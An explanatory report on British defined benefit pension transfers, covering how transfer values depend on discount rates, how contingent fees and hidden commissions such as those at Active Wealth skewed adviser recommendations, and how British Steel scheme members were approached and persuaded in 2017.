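# Conflicted advice on irreversible pension transfers and its lessons for AI persuasion

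## Defined benefit pensions and why a transfer cannot be undone

In a defined benefit pension transfer, a British saver permanently gives up a guaranteed retirement income for a lump sum, which goes into an investment pot in the saver's own name. After 2015 well over 100,000 people did this, most of them on the recommendation of a professional adviser, and many of those advisers earned a fee only if the client went ahead. People now ask AI assistants about such decisions. Yonder's *AI Consumer Research* surveyed 5,026 UK consumers in April 2026 for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial advice. About a third of those who had recently shopped for a pension or an investment had used AI to help. Among people who used AI to shop for any financial product, 58% had asked it to suggest what they should do. Only 40% of all respondents knew that nobody offers formal redress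 when a general-purpose chatbot's investment advice goes wrong. The FCA's *The Mills Review* (July 2026) reports that one in five UK adults are open to AI making decisions for them, and that pensions are among the areas where demand is strongest.

### Who carries the risk

A defined benefit (DB) pension pays a guaranteed income for life, based on the member's salary and years of service. The income usually rises each year to keep up with prices. In a defined contribution (DC) pension, the saver and usually the employer pay into an invested pot, and the eventual income depends on how much they paid in and how the investments performed.

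Investment risk is the chance that the money grows less than hoped, and longevity risk is the chance of outliving it. In a DB scheme the employer carries both. If markets fall, or members live longer than the actuaries assumed, the employer has to make up the shortfall and the pension stays the same. In a DC pension the saver carries both, and longevity risk is especially hard for one person to manage. A scheme with ten thousand members can plan for the average lifespan, because the money left by members who die early pays for those who reach 95. A single saver can't rely on the average, and must either spend slowly and probably die with money left, or spend comfortably and risk running out.

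If an employer fails, the Pension Protection Fund (PPF) takes over the scheme and pays reduced benefits. A member who leaves because the employer looks financially weak gives up that protection along with the pension, as the FCA's consumer guide *Considering a defined benefit pension transfer* (2020) points out.

### What a transfer value is

The transfer value is the lump sum that a DB scheme offers to pay to another pension provider if a member gives up the guaranteed income. According to XPS, a pensions consultancy, the scheme's trustees set the assumptions behind the calculation, such as how long the member will live and the return that money set aside today will earn before the scheme has to pay it out. That return is called the discount rate, and a small change in it has a large effect on the transfer value.

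A hypothetical pension scheme owes a 50-year-old member £10,000 a year from age 65, in today's prices, and its actuaries expect her to draw it for 22 years. For simplicity, we assume that each year's pension arrives at the end of the year, so the first payment is 16 years away and the last is 37.

If money earns nothing above inflation, the real discount rate is 0%, and the scheme needs the full 22 × £10,000 = £220,000 today.

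At a real rate of 2%, money set aside now grows while it waits, so the scheme needs less of it. A payment due in *t* years costs £10,000 ÷ 1.02^*t* today. The first payment costs about £7,280 and the last only about £4,810. All 22 together come to

£10,000 × [(1 − 1.02^−22) ÷ 0.02] ÷ 1.02^15 ≈ £131,000.

The same sum at other rates gives:

| Real discount rate | Value today of £10,000 a year from 65 |
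|---|---|
| −1% | £288,000 |
| 0% | £220,000 |
| 1% | £169,000 |
| 2% | £131,000 |
| 3% | £102,000 |

The pension is identical in every row. What changes is the price of providing it.

Schemes base their discount rates largely on the yields of gilts, which are UK government bonds. For years those yields were extremely low, sometimes below 0% in real terms. Stapleton, in *DMO sells 50-year linkers at record yield lows*, reported a sale of long-dated index-linked gilts (bonds whose payments rise with inflation) at a real yield of −1.32%, which meant investors accepted a certain loss after inflation in return for safety. Low discount rates raised transfer values, and an offer of twenty or thirty times the yearly pension looked like a windfall.

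The low yields that raised the offer also lowered what the member could safely earn on it. Suppose she takes the £220,000 and her investments match inflation after charges. She can pay herself £10,000 a year until she is 87, when the pot runs out, whereas the scheme would have kept paying. If charges and cautious investments leave her losing 1% a year in real terms, the pot pays in full only until she is 82. To get more than the scheme would have paid, she must take investment risk that pays off, or die early. Few people see the offer this way. In *Our ban on contingent charging and other remedies in 2020*, the FCA's evaluation of its own rules, Bridger, Capuano and Finlayson (2025) cite present bias, the tendency to overvalue what one can have now, as a reason why a large sum today appeals more than a safe income later.

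Then yields rose and transfer values fell. XPS keeps an index of the transfer value that a 64-year-old with a £10,000 pension could expect. It peaked at £270,000 at the end of November 2021, according to Investment International, and lost 36% over 2022 (XPS, *Pension transfer values fall by over a third during 2022*, 2023). On one day in September 2022, after a government budget alarmed the bond market, it touched £150,000, which XPS's *Turbulent market conditions cause transfer values to fall to record lows* (2022) blamed on gilt yields briefly reaching 5%. At the end of 2025 the index stood at £141,000 (XPS, 2026), so a member could expect little more than half as much as someone of the same age with the same pension at the peak.

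The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4534197* concerns Mr J, whose transfer value fell by nearly half between April 2022 and February 2023. He thought this was a mistake and asked for the old figure back. His confusion is easy to understand, since a transfer value quoted in pounds looks like a bank balance. But a lower transfer value does not reduce the pension of a member who stays in the scheme. The rise in yields that cut transfer values also made pensions cheaper for schemes to fund. By the Pension Protection Fund's figures for September 2026, the defined benefit schemes it protects held assets worth 135% of their liabilities, and those liabilities were at their lowest since 2007.

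### Why there is no way back

Once the scheme has paid the transfer value to another provider, it owes the member nothing more, and the member has no right to return the money and resume the pension. The nearest substitute is an annuity, an insurer's promise of an income for life, bought at the market price on the day. That price depends on the same bond yields as the transfer value.

Suppose the invented member leaves with £131,000 when the real rate is 2%, and the rate drops back to 0% soon afterwards. Replacing her old pension would then cost around £220,000, before any margin for the insurer. If she had instead left at 0% just before a rise to 2%, and kept the money in cash, she could have bought the income back and had a good deal left over. She cannot return to her original position in either case.

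A member who transfers out cannot return to the scheme, whereas one who stays can usually ask for another transfer value the next year, though it may be smaller. Mistakes can also take decades to show, because a pot that will run out when the member is 82 looks large enough at 60.

### The pension freedoms and the duty to take advice

Until 2015 most people with a DC pot used it to buy an annuity. In April of that year, reforms known as the pension freedoms began to let savers aged 55 and over draw on their pots more or less as they liked, subject to income tax. Savers withdrew £91.2 billion from pension pots in the year to March 2026 and accessed 1,047,008 plans for the first time, according to Actuarial Post's *£91bn taken from pensions in 2025/26 as annuity sales rise*.

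The freedoms applied to DC savers, so someone with a DB pension had to transfer to get them. A transfer also turned a stream of monthly payments into a sum they could spend, invest or leave to their children. Parliament saw the danger, and section 48 of the Pension Schemes Act 2015 requires a scheme's trustees to check that a member has taken advice before they let a transfer proceed, if the benefits given up are worth more than £30,000 (Hastings, 2017, *UK regulator fires warning shot at pension transfer firms*). The threshold is low, and our invented member's pension is worth more than three times as much in every row of the table.

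A specialist must give the advice or check it. Royal London's *Safeguarded benefits*, a guide for advisers, sets out the analysis they must do, including a comparison showing the cost of providing the same benefits in a DC scheme. That figure is the useful one for clients because they can compare it with the transfer offer.

The law requires members to take the advice but leaves them free to reject it. The requirement was meant to ensure that a qualified person explained the trade before anyone made it, but in practice it gave great influence to advisers whom clients could not judge. Bridger and colleagues note that people seldom bought this kind of advice, had little experience to compare it with, and struggled to find out the price because most firms did not publish their charges. Many advisers also stood to lose their fee if they recommended staying.

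### Who should stay and who might gain

The FCA and the Pensions Regulator, which oversees workplace schemes, believe that most people are better off keeping a DB pension. A leaver gives up the inflation-linked income and whatever the scheme would have paid to dependants, takes on both risks, and starts paying charges to a pension provider and investment managers out of the pot. A person with other money can bear this, but it is much worse for someone whose DB pension is the main source of retirement income. The FCA lists such people first among those for whom a transfer is probably wrong. The list also includes people who could achieve their aim another way. For example, a parent who wants to leave something to the family may be able to do it with life insurance and keep the pension.

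Serious ill health is the clearest case for transferring. If the invented member has an illness that will probably kill her at 70, the scheme will probably pay her only five years of pension, £50,000 in all, plus any income due to her dependants. The transfer value, which assumes she will live longer, could be £131,000 or £220,000, and she could leave what remains of it to her family. People with ample other income may also reasonably prefer flexibility to a guarantee they do not need. The FCA also accepts that a transfer may, in rare cases, help someone in serious financial difficulty, though it generally reduces their long-term security.

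Most people who transferred say they are happy, but this is weak evidence against the advice to stay. In the FCA's Financial Lives survey of May 2024, which Bridger and colleagues discuss, net satisfaction among people who had moved from DB to DC in the previous four years was 68%. The sample was only 218 people, and four years is too short to find out whether the money will run out.

The other is harder to dismiss, because a transfer can leave the member better off. Broadstone, a consultancy, tracks an example member who left a scheme in 2018 at age 50 with a £10,000 pension, and whose pot has earned the return on a broad market index. Under the FCA's compensation method, that member was about £57,000 worse off in the second quarter of 2023 for having left. Actuarial Post's *DB transfer compensation estimated to drop further for Q4 26* estimates a gain of around £65,000 for the last quarter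 of 2026. The position improved because rising bond yields made the lost pension cheaper to replace and the pot grew.

Some people therefore gained by leaving, including some whose advisers had no good reason to recommend it. But the adviser in 2018 did not know that yields would rise, and the swing of £122,000 in three and a half years gives a fair idea of the risk that the member took over from the employer. The central estimate also assumes a sensible investment. Broadstone still finds losses where the pot was invested poorly or the transfer was older, and the British Steel workers who left their scheme in 2017 often ended up in risky, expensive funds with high exit fees. Whether advice was suitable depends on the client's needs, finances and tolerance of risk at the time, so a good outcome later does not show that the advice was suitable.

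### How many people took the advice

The FCA told advisers to start by assuming that a transfer was unlikely to suit the client, but they recommended one in most cases. The FCA's *Defined benefit pension transfers* covers over 99% of the firms with permission to advise on transfers. Between April 2015 and September 2018, these firms advised 234,951 scheme members and recommended a transfer to 162,047 of them, or 69%. The average transfer value was £352,303, which for many households would have been the largest sum they ever had to decide about. A UK Parliament committee put the average for members who left the British Steel scheme at £400,000.

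The 69% excludes people who dropped out after a first conversation, known as triage, which firms often held before clients paid for advice. Counting those people lowers the share to 55%. The returns also do not record whether any particular recommendation was right. People with good reasons to transfer, such as a terminal diagnosis, are more likely to ask for advice, and this surely explains part of the figure. But it would have to explain a very large part for the figure to fit easily with the regulator's starting point.

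The share later fell somewhat. From October 2018 to March 2020 advisers recommended a transfer to 46% of the 108,124 people who considered one, including those at the triage stage, according to the FCA's *Defined benefit pension transfers market data October 2018-March 2020*. The FCA still judged the proportion "too high" when it published its new rules, *PS20/6 Pension transfer advice*, in June 2020. In 2019/20, the last financial year before those rules, firms advised 58,956 people on pensions worth £21.6 billion, and 32,452 transfers went through.

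## How advisers were paid and what it did to their advice

Most of the firms behind these figures were paid only if the client transferred, an arrangement regulators call contingent charging. Henry Tapper, a director of the actuarial firm First Actuarial, described the usual terms to MPs in December 2017 (Work and Pensions Committee, *Pension Freedom and Choice*, 2017). He had been talking to British Steel workers, whose transfer values were typically around £300,000. Their advisers usually charged 2%, or about £6,000 on a transfer of that size, and many had no way to collect a fee if they recommended anything else.

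The fee came out of the pension money after the transfer, so clients never had to pay it out of pocket. The FCA's *Pension transfer advice* (2020) observes that clients did not weigh the cost, which looked tiny beside the transfer value. A fee of close to £10,000 was not unusual.

### What each recommendation paid

Suppose a client has a transfer value of £300,000. Using 2018 data, the FCA estimated that full advice took 20 to 25 hours and should cost £2,500 to £3,500, including overheads and a reasonable profit. If the advice costs £3,000 and the client transfers, the firm collects £6,000 and has £3,000 left over. If the client stays, the firm collects nothing for the same £3,000 of work. Because the firm bears that cost either way, a recommendation to transfer is worth £6,000 more to it than a recommendation to stay.

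Advising 100 such clients costs the firm £300,000, and 50 of them must transfer for its fees to cover that. If the work costs £2,500 a case, the firm needs about 42 transfers, and if it costs £3,500, about 58. An adviser who shared the regulator's view that most people should stay could not have made a living from these fees alone.

Real firms could reduce this problem by screening people out at triage and by doing less analysis when the answer was clearly "no". If a recommendation to stay cost only £1,000 of work, the firm would break even with 25 transfers in a hundred. But these savings apply only to easy cases. A close case needs the full 20 hours, so the clients who cost the firm the most are those with close cases who are advised to stay.

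Competitors could undercut firms that charged for every recommendation by offering supposedly free advice. The FCA gave this as a reason for acting on the whole market. Clients who transferred paid for the advice given to those who did not, which helps to explain why fees were so far above the estimated cost of the work. Bridger and colleagues found that the average fee for clients advised to transfer rose from about £5,500 to £6,900 in the two years before the rules changed.

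The FCA's *Improving the quality of pension transfer advice* summarises responses to an earlier consultation, in which several firms defended charging more for a transfer because it takes more work and leaves the adviser open to claims for years afterwards. Many firms charged every client a fee and added another if the transfer went ahead. The FCA later accepted that arranging a transfer has real costs, but thought they were a small part of the total charge and noted that firms also need insurance to advise clients to stay.

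The risk of a claim probably made advisers more cautious in well-run firms that expected to be around in twenty years. But the fee arrives within months, while a claim may not come until the client's money starts to run out, and by then the firm may not exist.

### The yearly charge that followed

Bridger and colleagues report that, before the reform, about 75% of clients who transferred also agreed to pay for continued advice on the new pot. This ongoing advice charge comes out of the pot every year, and the FCA noted that clients could be paying it throughout a retirement of 20 to 30 years. Someone who stays in a defined benefit scheme has no pot to manage, so the adviser earns nothing from them after the first meeting.

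Rates varied between firms. For example, a client might have £294,000 left after the initial fee, pay 0.5% of the balance each year, and draw the pot down evenly to nothing over 20 years, with growth just matching inflation. The average balance would be £147,000, so the charge would average £735 a year and total £14,700.

| | Client transfers | Client stays |
|---|---|---|
| Initial fee (2% of £300,000) | £6,000 | £0 |
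| Cost of the initial advice | −£3,000 | −£3,000 |
| Ongoing charges over 20 years | £14,700 | £0 |
| Total | £17,700 | −£3,000 |

The adviser has to do some work for the yearly charge, so the £14,700 is income, not profit. Over 30 years, the same assumptions give about £22,000. Over 20 years, the yearly charge is worth more than the initial fee if its rate is above roughly 0.2%.

The table also shows that if the firm charges a flat £3,000 whatever it recommends, the gap between the recommendations shrinks from £20,700 to £14,700, so most of the incentive remains. Many respondents to the FCA's 2019 consultation regarded ongoing advice as the greater conflict of interest, whether or not they wanted to ban contingent fees.

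A percentage charge gives the adviser a reason to look after the pot once the client has transferred, since the adviser earns more from a bigger pot, but no reason to ask whether the client should transfer at all.

### Active Wealth's hidden commissions

Clients could find these charges in their paperwork, but the British Steel case also involved money they did not know about. Since 2012 the FCA's rules have forbidden advisers to take commission from the companies whose investments they recommend, so that they do not pick whichever product pays them most. Active Wealth, a small advice firm in the West Midlands, got round that rule for about three years.

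Active Wealth's official fees were modest. According to the FCA's *Decision Notice* (2023), the firm typically charged a flat fee of about £1,500 and gave half to the introducer, the business that had found the client. That left it about £750 for advising on what might be the client's largest asset. This arrangement broke no rules. Over three years the firm paid its director and sole owner, Darren Reynolds, a total salary of £12,425.

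Most of the money came through two other companies. One claimed to administer small employers' pension schemes and the other claimed to do paperwork for advice firms, but almost all of their income came from the issuers of investments that Active Wealth recommended. Judging by the agreements that the FCA obtained, the issuers paid between 4% and 17% of the sums invested. The two companies' bank accounts show more than £4 million in commission in total.

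So each £100,000 that a client put into one of these investments could bring in between £4,000 and £17,000, compared with the £750 that Active Wealth kept from its fee. None of it was payable until the client had transferred the money out of their defined benefit scheme.

Reynolds received £1,014,976 in all, more than 80 times the official salary. The total includes direct payments, money routed through a further company, a vehicle costing £41,475 and £12,599 in legal fees. The other advisers also received such payments. One of them, whom the FCA had not approved to advise clients at the firm, earned £17,324 from Active Wealth and £390,617 from the two companies, including payments to a company the adviser controlled.

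The commissions depended on the product. From March 2015 to September 2016 the firm recommended that at least 288 clients put money into a portfolio of mini-bonds, which are company loans that the lender cannot easily sell on. About 150 British Steel members transferred, or took steps to transfer, on Active Wealth's advice, and the firm steered about 140 of them towards two funds that paid one of the companies £1,080,628. Clients were not told about the commissions.

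Reynolds said that the payments from one company were advances on a loan. The FCA rejected this because the company's balance sheet showed no loan and its liquidators did not believe there was one. Reynolds then took the case to the Upper Tribunal, but disputed only whether the FCA had acted in time and how it had calculated the penalty. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2026), the Tribunal agreed that Reynolds was "a corrupt and dishonest man lacking integrity".

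Pay clearly corrupted the advice at Active Wealth, but that firm is a poor guide to the nearly 2,500 others. The FCA accepts that a large proportion of the advice to transfer was suitable, and most advisers who charged 2% did so openly and legally. It is harder to tell whether that kind of pay also made their advice worse.

### The dispute over causation

In October 2018 the FCA said its evidence did not show that contingent charging was "the main driver of poor outcomes for customers". In its policy paper it called any causal link "difficult to prove" and described charging as one possible cause among several. Its reviews also found firms that were not competent to give this advice, and incompetence would lead to bad recommendations however advisers were paid.

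By 2020 the Financial Conduct Authority had decided to ban contingent fees, with some exceptions, but the evidence on whether they caused bad advice had not improved much. It had considered testing the link with its reviews of client files and concluded that this would not work. A firm that gained from a contingent fee usually stood to gain from ongoing charges as well, so the regulator could not tell which of the two had led to a bad recommendation. Contingent charging was also so common that it could not be robustly compared with other ways of charging.

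Opponents of the ban emphasised this. King reported in *PIMFA calls on FCA to 'raise the bar'* that PIMFA, a trade body for advisers, thought contingent charging was not the underlying cause, although it agreed that too many people had transferred. Hymans Robertson, an actuarial firm, noted in June 2020 that the FCA's review had found no compelling evidence of a correlation. Some firms pointed to bad advice in exercises where an employer improves the transfer offer to encourage members to leave, and where the adviser's fee did not depend on the outcome. These cases show that bad advice can occur without contingent fees, but they are weaker evidence of how much harm the fees do, because an employer running such an exercise has its own reasons for wanting members to leave.

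Critics also found it inconsistent that the FCA still allowed contingent fees for ordinary investment advice. The FCA estimated that around 95% of that advice was suitable, compared with almost 70% of pension transfer advice. If contingent fees go with mostly suitable advice in one market, they may not be the cause of unsuitable advice in the other.

But an identical bias can produce both figures. Suppose advisers say yes to every client who should go ahead and to half of those who should not. If 90% of clients should go ahead, 5% of all clients get bad advice. If only 40% should, 30% do. These numbers are invented, but any bias towards yes does little damage where yes is usually right and a great deal where most people should say no. The regulator believed that most people should not transfer their pensions.

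A better test would compare the advice that similar clients received from firms that charged in different ways. Some firms charged no clients on a contingent basis, and Bridger and colleagues used them as a comparison group to study which firms left the market after the ban. They did not measure the suitability of advice, which they judged too costly and too hard to do well. The comparison would still have been difficult to interpret, since a client determined to transfer may avoid a firm that charges even when it advises against transferring.

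The British evidence therefore doesn't establish how much of the bad advice contingent fees caused. The case against the fees rests on the size and direction of the incentive, and on findings from other markets where researchers could observe bad advice more directly.

### Commission and advice in other markets

Bad financial advice is usually hard to prove because the right answer depends on the client. Researchers get round this by looking for dominated options, which leave the buyer worse off than another available choice whatever happens. If advisers keep recommending one, the client's circumstances cannot be the reason.

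Life insurance in India is a good example. Term insurance pays out only if the holder dies within a set period. Whole-life and endowment policies combine that cover with savings and cost much more. In *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2013) compared an endowment policy that cost a 35-year-old man 25,186 rupees a year for 16 years with term cover for the same basic sum at 2,767 rupees a year. A buyer who took the term policy and put the difference into government savings certificates would have more cover every year and, after 25 years, savings worth 50% more than the endowment policy paid.

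The agent had the opposite incentive. At one Indian bank that sold policies for the insurer MetLife, first-year commission was up to 35% of the premium on savings-type policies and up to 25% on term cover. At those maximum rates, the commission on the two premiums above would be about 8,800 rupees for the savings policy and 690 rupees for the term policy.

The researchers trained people to visit insurance agents as customers, using memorised scripts. The customers said they wanted protection against risk and preferred to save in a bank, so term cover was the right product for them. Agents recommended it in 9% of the pilot visits. In the main experiments, they recommended the dominated products in 60% to 90% of visits, depending on what the customer said. Customers who seemed to know less about insurance got worse advice.

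In an experiment published in 2017, Anagol and colleagues varied both what customers needed and what they already believed. Insurance agents responded to a customer's mistaken belief as strongly as to the customer's need, even when correcting the mistake would have earned them a higher commission. A likely explanation is that contradicting a customer risks losing the sale, so agents preferred a surer commission on the wrong policy to a less certain one on the right policy. Pension transfer advisers on contingent fees face a similar risk, since they earn nothing unless the client goes ahead.

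Every agent in these visits worked for commission, so the study could not compare them with agents who were paid differently. The best evidence that pay was driving the advice came from a change in the law. When agents had to disclose their commission on one type of policy, they recommended it much less and instead recommended others with high commissions that were still hidden.

In *Brokers versus Retail Investors*, Egan (2019) got closer to isolating the effect of pay by studying a market in convertible bonds where cheap and expensive versions of otherwise identical bonds were on sale at once. Brokers typically earned twice the fee for selling the expensive version. In an earlier draft, Egan (2014) found that investors bought more of the expensive bonds than the cheap ones, and concluded that brokers' incentives were partly responsible. Clients' needs can't explain the pattern, because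 both versions met the same needs.

A pension transfer is a different sort of decision from buying a policy or a bond, and neither study shows what share of British transfers resulted from the fees. Both show that advisers often recommend what pays them more when the client cannot easily judge the product. The conflicts they studied were smaller in one respect, because an Indian agent could earn something from the suitable policy and Egan's brokers could earn something from the cheap bond, whereas a British adviser on a purely contingent fee earned nothing for advising a client to stay.

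*Advisors with Hidden Motives* (2021), a theoretical paper, considers clients who know that some products pay the adviser more but don't know which ones. Reputation can still protect these clients over time if they see how their investments turn out, because they can stop trusting an adviser whose recommendations go badly. Someone who transfers a pension once, and may not notice a mistake for decades, has very little opportunity to do this.

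### Bias without bad intent

Some advisers gave advice they knew was wrong because they were paid to, but there is good evidence that many financial advisers believe their own bad advice.

*The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) uses data on a large sample of Canadian advisers, including how they invested their own money. The advisers bought expensive, actively managed funds, traded often, chased recent returns and diversified too little, and they advised their clients to do the same. Their own net returns were −3% a year, about the same as their clients'. They kept investing this way after leaving the industry, which suggests they hadn't held these portfolios just to persuade clients to buy them.

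Conflicts of interest remained. *Costly Financial Advice* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2015), an early version of the work, found trades that served only the adviser. But most of the differences in advisers' earnings came from differences in their beliefs.

An adviser has a sincere bias when their advice leans in a direction that pays and they believe it is right. Pay can still be the cause, since it affects who stays in the job. Suppose two honest advisers each see a hundred clients with £300,000 transfer values, and the work costs £3,000 per client. One thinks that 20 of the clients should transfer and the other thinks that 80 should. With a 2% contingent fee, charged only when a client transfers, the cautious adviser brings in £120,000 against costs of £300,000, while the enthusiastic one brings in £480,000. After a few years the enthusiastic adviser has a growing firm and trains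 new staff, and the cautious one has probably stopped giving this kind of advice, so the advice available to the public has become worse without anyone lying to a client.

No British study has examined whether transfer advisers gave up their own defined benefit pensions, so we can't say how many believed their own advice. Their sincerity matters to regulators because a search for hidden payments will catch a firm like Active Wealth but will find nothing at a firm whose advisers are simply too keen on transfers. The only sign of a problem at such a firm may be the pattern of its recommendations. The FCA's data contained such a pattern, with over 60% of firms advising at least three-quarters of their clients to transfer.

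An adviser with a sincere bias is also badly placed to argue with a client who already wants to leave. Tapper found that steelworkers received a lot of very good advice, especially from local firms. But many members were angry with their employer and wanted out, and many advisers went along with this without asking them to consider the long-term consequences. Some of those advisers may have been thinking of the £6,000, while others may have thought the client was right.

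## How British Steel members were approached, persuaded and signed up

Many steelworkers already wanted to leave their pension scheme before they spoke to any adviser. Their employer was in trouble, the scheme was about to close, and they had a few months to decide what to do with a pension that was often their largest asset.

### Tata Steel's difficulties and the Time to Choose

Tata Steel UK took over British Steel in 2007, along with one of the country's largest defined benefit schemes, which had about 130,000 members. At the end of 2015 the scheme had £13.3 billion and needed roughly £700 million more to cover the pensions it owed. In March 2016, during a slump in the world steel market, Tata announced that it might sell all or part of its UK business. A year later the scheme closed to further saving, so workers kept the pensions they had earned but could add nothing to them. The FCA's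 expert report *Pension Transfer Advice to British Steel Pension Scheme (“BSPS”) members* (2022) reviews these events to establish what an adviser could have known at each point.

Alasdair McDiarmid of Community, the main steel union, told MPs that Tata had been trying to close the scheme since 2009, and that workers had accepted worse terms to keep it open (Work and Pensions Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2017). He was speaking on 13 December 2017, nine days before members had to decide.

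In September 2017 the Pensions Regulator approved a rare procedure that lets an employer close to insolvency cut its ties with a pension scheme. In return, Tata Steel UK paid £550 million and gave up a 33% stake in the company. The old scheme would now pass into the Pension Protection Fund (PPF), and members had until 22 December to choose what would happen to their own pensions. They had two official options and a third that the trustees mentioned in the information packs:

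- **Join a new scheme, BSPS2.** It would pay the same starting pension as the old one, with smaller yearly increases. Tata would stand behind it, but it would go ahead only if it met certain conditions.
- **Stay in the old scheme and move into the PPF.** Pensioners would keep their full pension. Members who had not yet retired would get 90% of theirs, up to a cap that then applied to large pensions. Future increases would usually be smaller too.
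- **Transfer out.** Members more than a year from the scheme's normal retirement age could take a transfer value instead.

About 40,000 members were not yet drawing a pension and could consider the third option. According to the FCA's *British Steel Pension Scheme transfers* (2024), around 7,700 of them transferred after taking advice, and an estimated 46% of that advice was unsuitable, which would be about 3,500 people. The National Audit Office (NAO), which scrutinises public spending, counts 7,834 transfers and found that members took advice before 95% of them. By either count, about one in five eligible members transferred.

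The 46% is an estimate, but firms reached a similar figure when a compensation scheme that the FCA introduced in 2022 required them to review their own British Steel advice. They rated 1,079 cases (49%) unsuitable and 1,073 suitable, and could not assess another 34. They had reason to be lenient, because they might have to pay compensation for advice they rated unsuitable. The reviews also left out firms that had already collapsed, including Active Wealth.

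Suitability is a judgement, and the regulator can get it wrong. In *Fenech & Dunne v FCA* (2026), a separate dispute about defined benefit transfers, the Upper Tribunal found that most of the advice in the sample it considered was suitable. But in the British Steel case, the regulator's and the firms' estimates of how much advice was suitable were within a few percentage points of each other, even though the two sides had opposite interests in the result.

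### Why members wanted to leave

David Neilly had worked at the Port Talbot steelworks for 34 years and was in the middle of transferring when he spoke to MPs. He said his pension had kept shrinking, starting with the loss of his right to retire at 50. When he saw the figures for BSPS2, he thought he would have to work until 60 or 65, after most of a lifetime on shifts. His mentor, also a steelmaker, had died at 65. Neilly compared the scheme to a £15 billion cake with one small slice that was his, and he had decided to take it now.

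Stefan Zaitschenko, a retired steel engineer who helped run a Facebook group for members, told the Work and Pensions Committee that two motives came up repeatedly. People felt let down and no longer trusted what would happen to their pension, and they wanted control of their money.

Mistrust of Tata was understandable, and it was a reason to be wary of BSPS2, which Tata would sponsor. It was a much weaker reason to give up a guaranteed pension altogether, because the PPF would pay whether or not Tata survived. But members had come to think of the PPF as the place where failed pensions went. The FCA's experts thought advisers should have presented it as a valid option and not given the impression that it was the worst outcome.

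Transfer values from the scheme had also risen sharply in 2017. In April the trustees changed the basis of the calculation, which raised the offer to anyone more than two years from retirement, with the largest increases for the youngest. In August they cut the deduction for the scheme's shortfall from 8% to 5%, which added £12,000 to a transfer value of £400,000 before the deduction. Someone who had asked for a quotation in 2016 and asked again a year later could be offered far more for the same pension.

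Allan Johnston, who chaired the trustees, told MPs that about 1,780 transfers, finished or under way, would remove some £760 million from the scheme. That is about £427,000 each, consistent with the £400,000 average that the UK Parliament committee reported. Johnston personally had to approve any transfer over £1 million, and had approved about 20.

Some of the reasons for hurrying were real. Transfer values from BSPS2 were likely to be lower, because its benefits were worth less, and the PPF did not allow transfers at all. Johnston did not want members to go, but he conceded that those set on leaving were "better going now". Members also did not have to feel that they were abandoning their colleagues. At each of the three trustees' roadshow sessions Zaitschenko attended, a representative of the scheme's actuary assured the audience that the scheme would remain viable even if every eligible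 member left.

Steelworkers who met an adviser in the autumn of 2017 often needed little persuading, because they were angry and worried, had been quoted a large transfer value in writing, and had heard one or two good arguments for acting soon.

### Looking for someone to ask

Members who wanted to talk the decision through could find hardly anyone to help. The trustees had set up helplines, but only to compare BSPS2 with the PPF. Helpline staff sent anyone who asked about a transfer to the scheme's pensions office, where 18 people were dealing with more than 12,000 requests for quotations. One member reported ringing 207 times before getting through. The scheme's director of pensions, Derek Mulholland, said many callers wanted financial advice, which his staff could not give. Unions could name an approved adviser but not give advice themselves. The Pensions Advisory Service, a free public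 guidance service, could talk people through the issues, and several members told Henry Tapper they wished they had called it sooner.

Workers filled part of the gap themselves. The Facebook group had 5,100 people, and its organisers built up a library of answers. Zaitschenko was careful to call what they offered counselling, not advice. The trustees had decided against support pages on Facebook because they thought many members would not use them, according to the pensions magazine IPE, citing the Rookes review of the support members received.

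Talk among workmates also created pressure. Zaitschenko said people were hearing that the pension freedoms were the best thing since sliced bread. A colleague who had just transferred could say that the money had arrived and the adviser was pleasant, but he wouldn't know for 20 or 30 years whether the money would last. The recommendations that went around the steelworks were therefore mostly about how easy it had been to leave. The same networks could also spread warnings, and McDiarmid credited the group's organisers with helping to bring the crooks to public attention.

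Rich Caddy, a shift manager on Teesside, was one of those organisers and had been running the group for about a year and a half. He was better informed than most members but still ended up with an adviser he was unsure about. He had followed the usual suggestion to see several advisers and pick one he was comfortable with. The first did not convince him. He found another he liked, but that firm told him it had stopped taking new clients. With a deadline approaching, he went back to the first adviser, who could get the transfer through in time. He told MPs he was still not sure what he was doing by transferring.

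Zaitschenko explained why this happened. About 13,000 people had asked for transfer values, and they lived in just a few areas: Port Talbot, Scunthorpe, Teesside, parts of Scotland and South Yorkshire. Careful firms took time over each case, so they limited how many clients they took on, and the members who acted first filled their places. Those who learned about transfers only when the packs arrived in October had to choose from the remaining firms, which included those that could always take more clients because they spent only an hour on each.

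### Introducers

Introducers approached some members directly. At the December hearing, MPs asked about firms that had waited outside the official roadshows, held breakfast sessions, and offered meals of sausage or chicken and chips to anyone who would come and hear about their pension. The MPs were repeating press reports and what people had told them. No witness described attending one of these meals, so the hearing did not establish what was said at them. Tapper agreed with an MP that a pub was entirely the wrong setting for a decision about a pension.

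A meal cost very little compared with a £400,000 transfer, and it bought an hour with a worried member when the pensions office was not answering the phone.

Introducers did not need the FCA's permission as long as they did not give advice. Megan Butler, then the FCA's director of supervision, argued that this limited the harm they could do, because a regulated adviser still had to advise the client, who would have the protection that came with regulated advice. She also warned MPs that the chain from introducer to adviser to investment fund was full of conflicts of interest.

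That protection was weak at Active Wealth. According to the FCA's decision notice against the firm's owner, Darren Reynolds, introducers sometimes held the first meeting and collected the information about the client's finances, objectives and attitude to risk on which the adviser was supposed to base a recommendation. Introducers also received part of the hidden commission, so they earned more if the client invested in a product that paid it. One introducer, whose own firm had no permission to advise on pension transfers, gave pension advice to Active Wealth's clients, and Reynolds signed declarations that he had given the advice himself.

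Similar gaps could occur between respectable firms. The experts who reported to the FCA had seen cases in which the specialist responsible for the transfer advice had no direct contact with the member. If an introducing firm wrote down that the member wanted "flexibility", the specialist had no way to find out what the member had meant or whether the member had chosen that word.

### What Active Wealth told its clients

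Active Wealth advised 153 British Steel members to transfer, and Reynolds dealt with most of them himself. After the first meeting, a member of staff compared the client's scheme benefits with what a private pension might provide. An adviser then met the client and made a recommendation. Sometimes the client signed the transfer forms at that meeting.

The FCA's account of these conversations relies on what clients told it afterwards. Some remembered Reynolds calling the transfer a "no brainer", or warning that they would "lose everything" unless they left as soon as possible. Others remembered no recommendation, and said Reynolds simply "went along" with their request to transfer. The notice contains no fuller record of his words, so it is impossible to say how he built up to these claims or whether he used a regular pitch.

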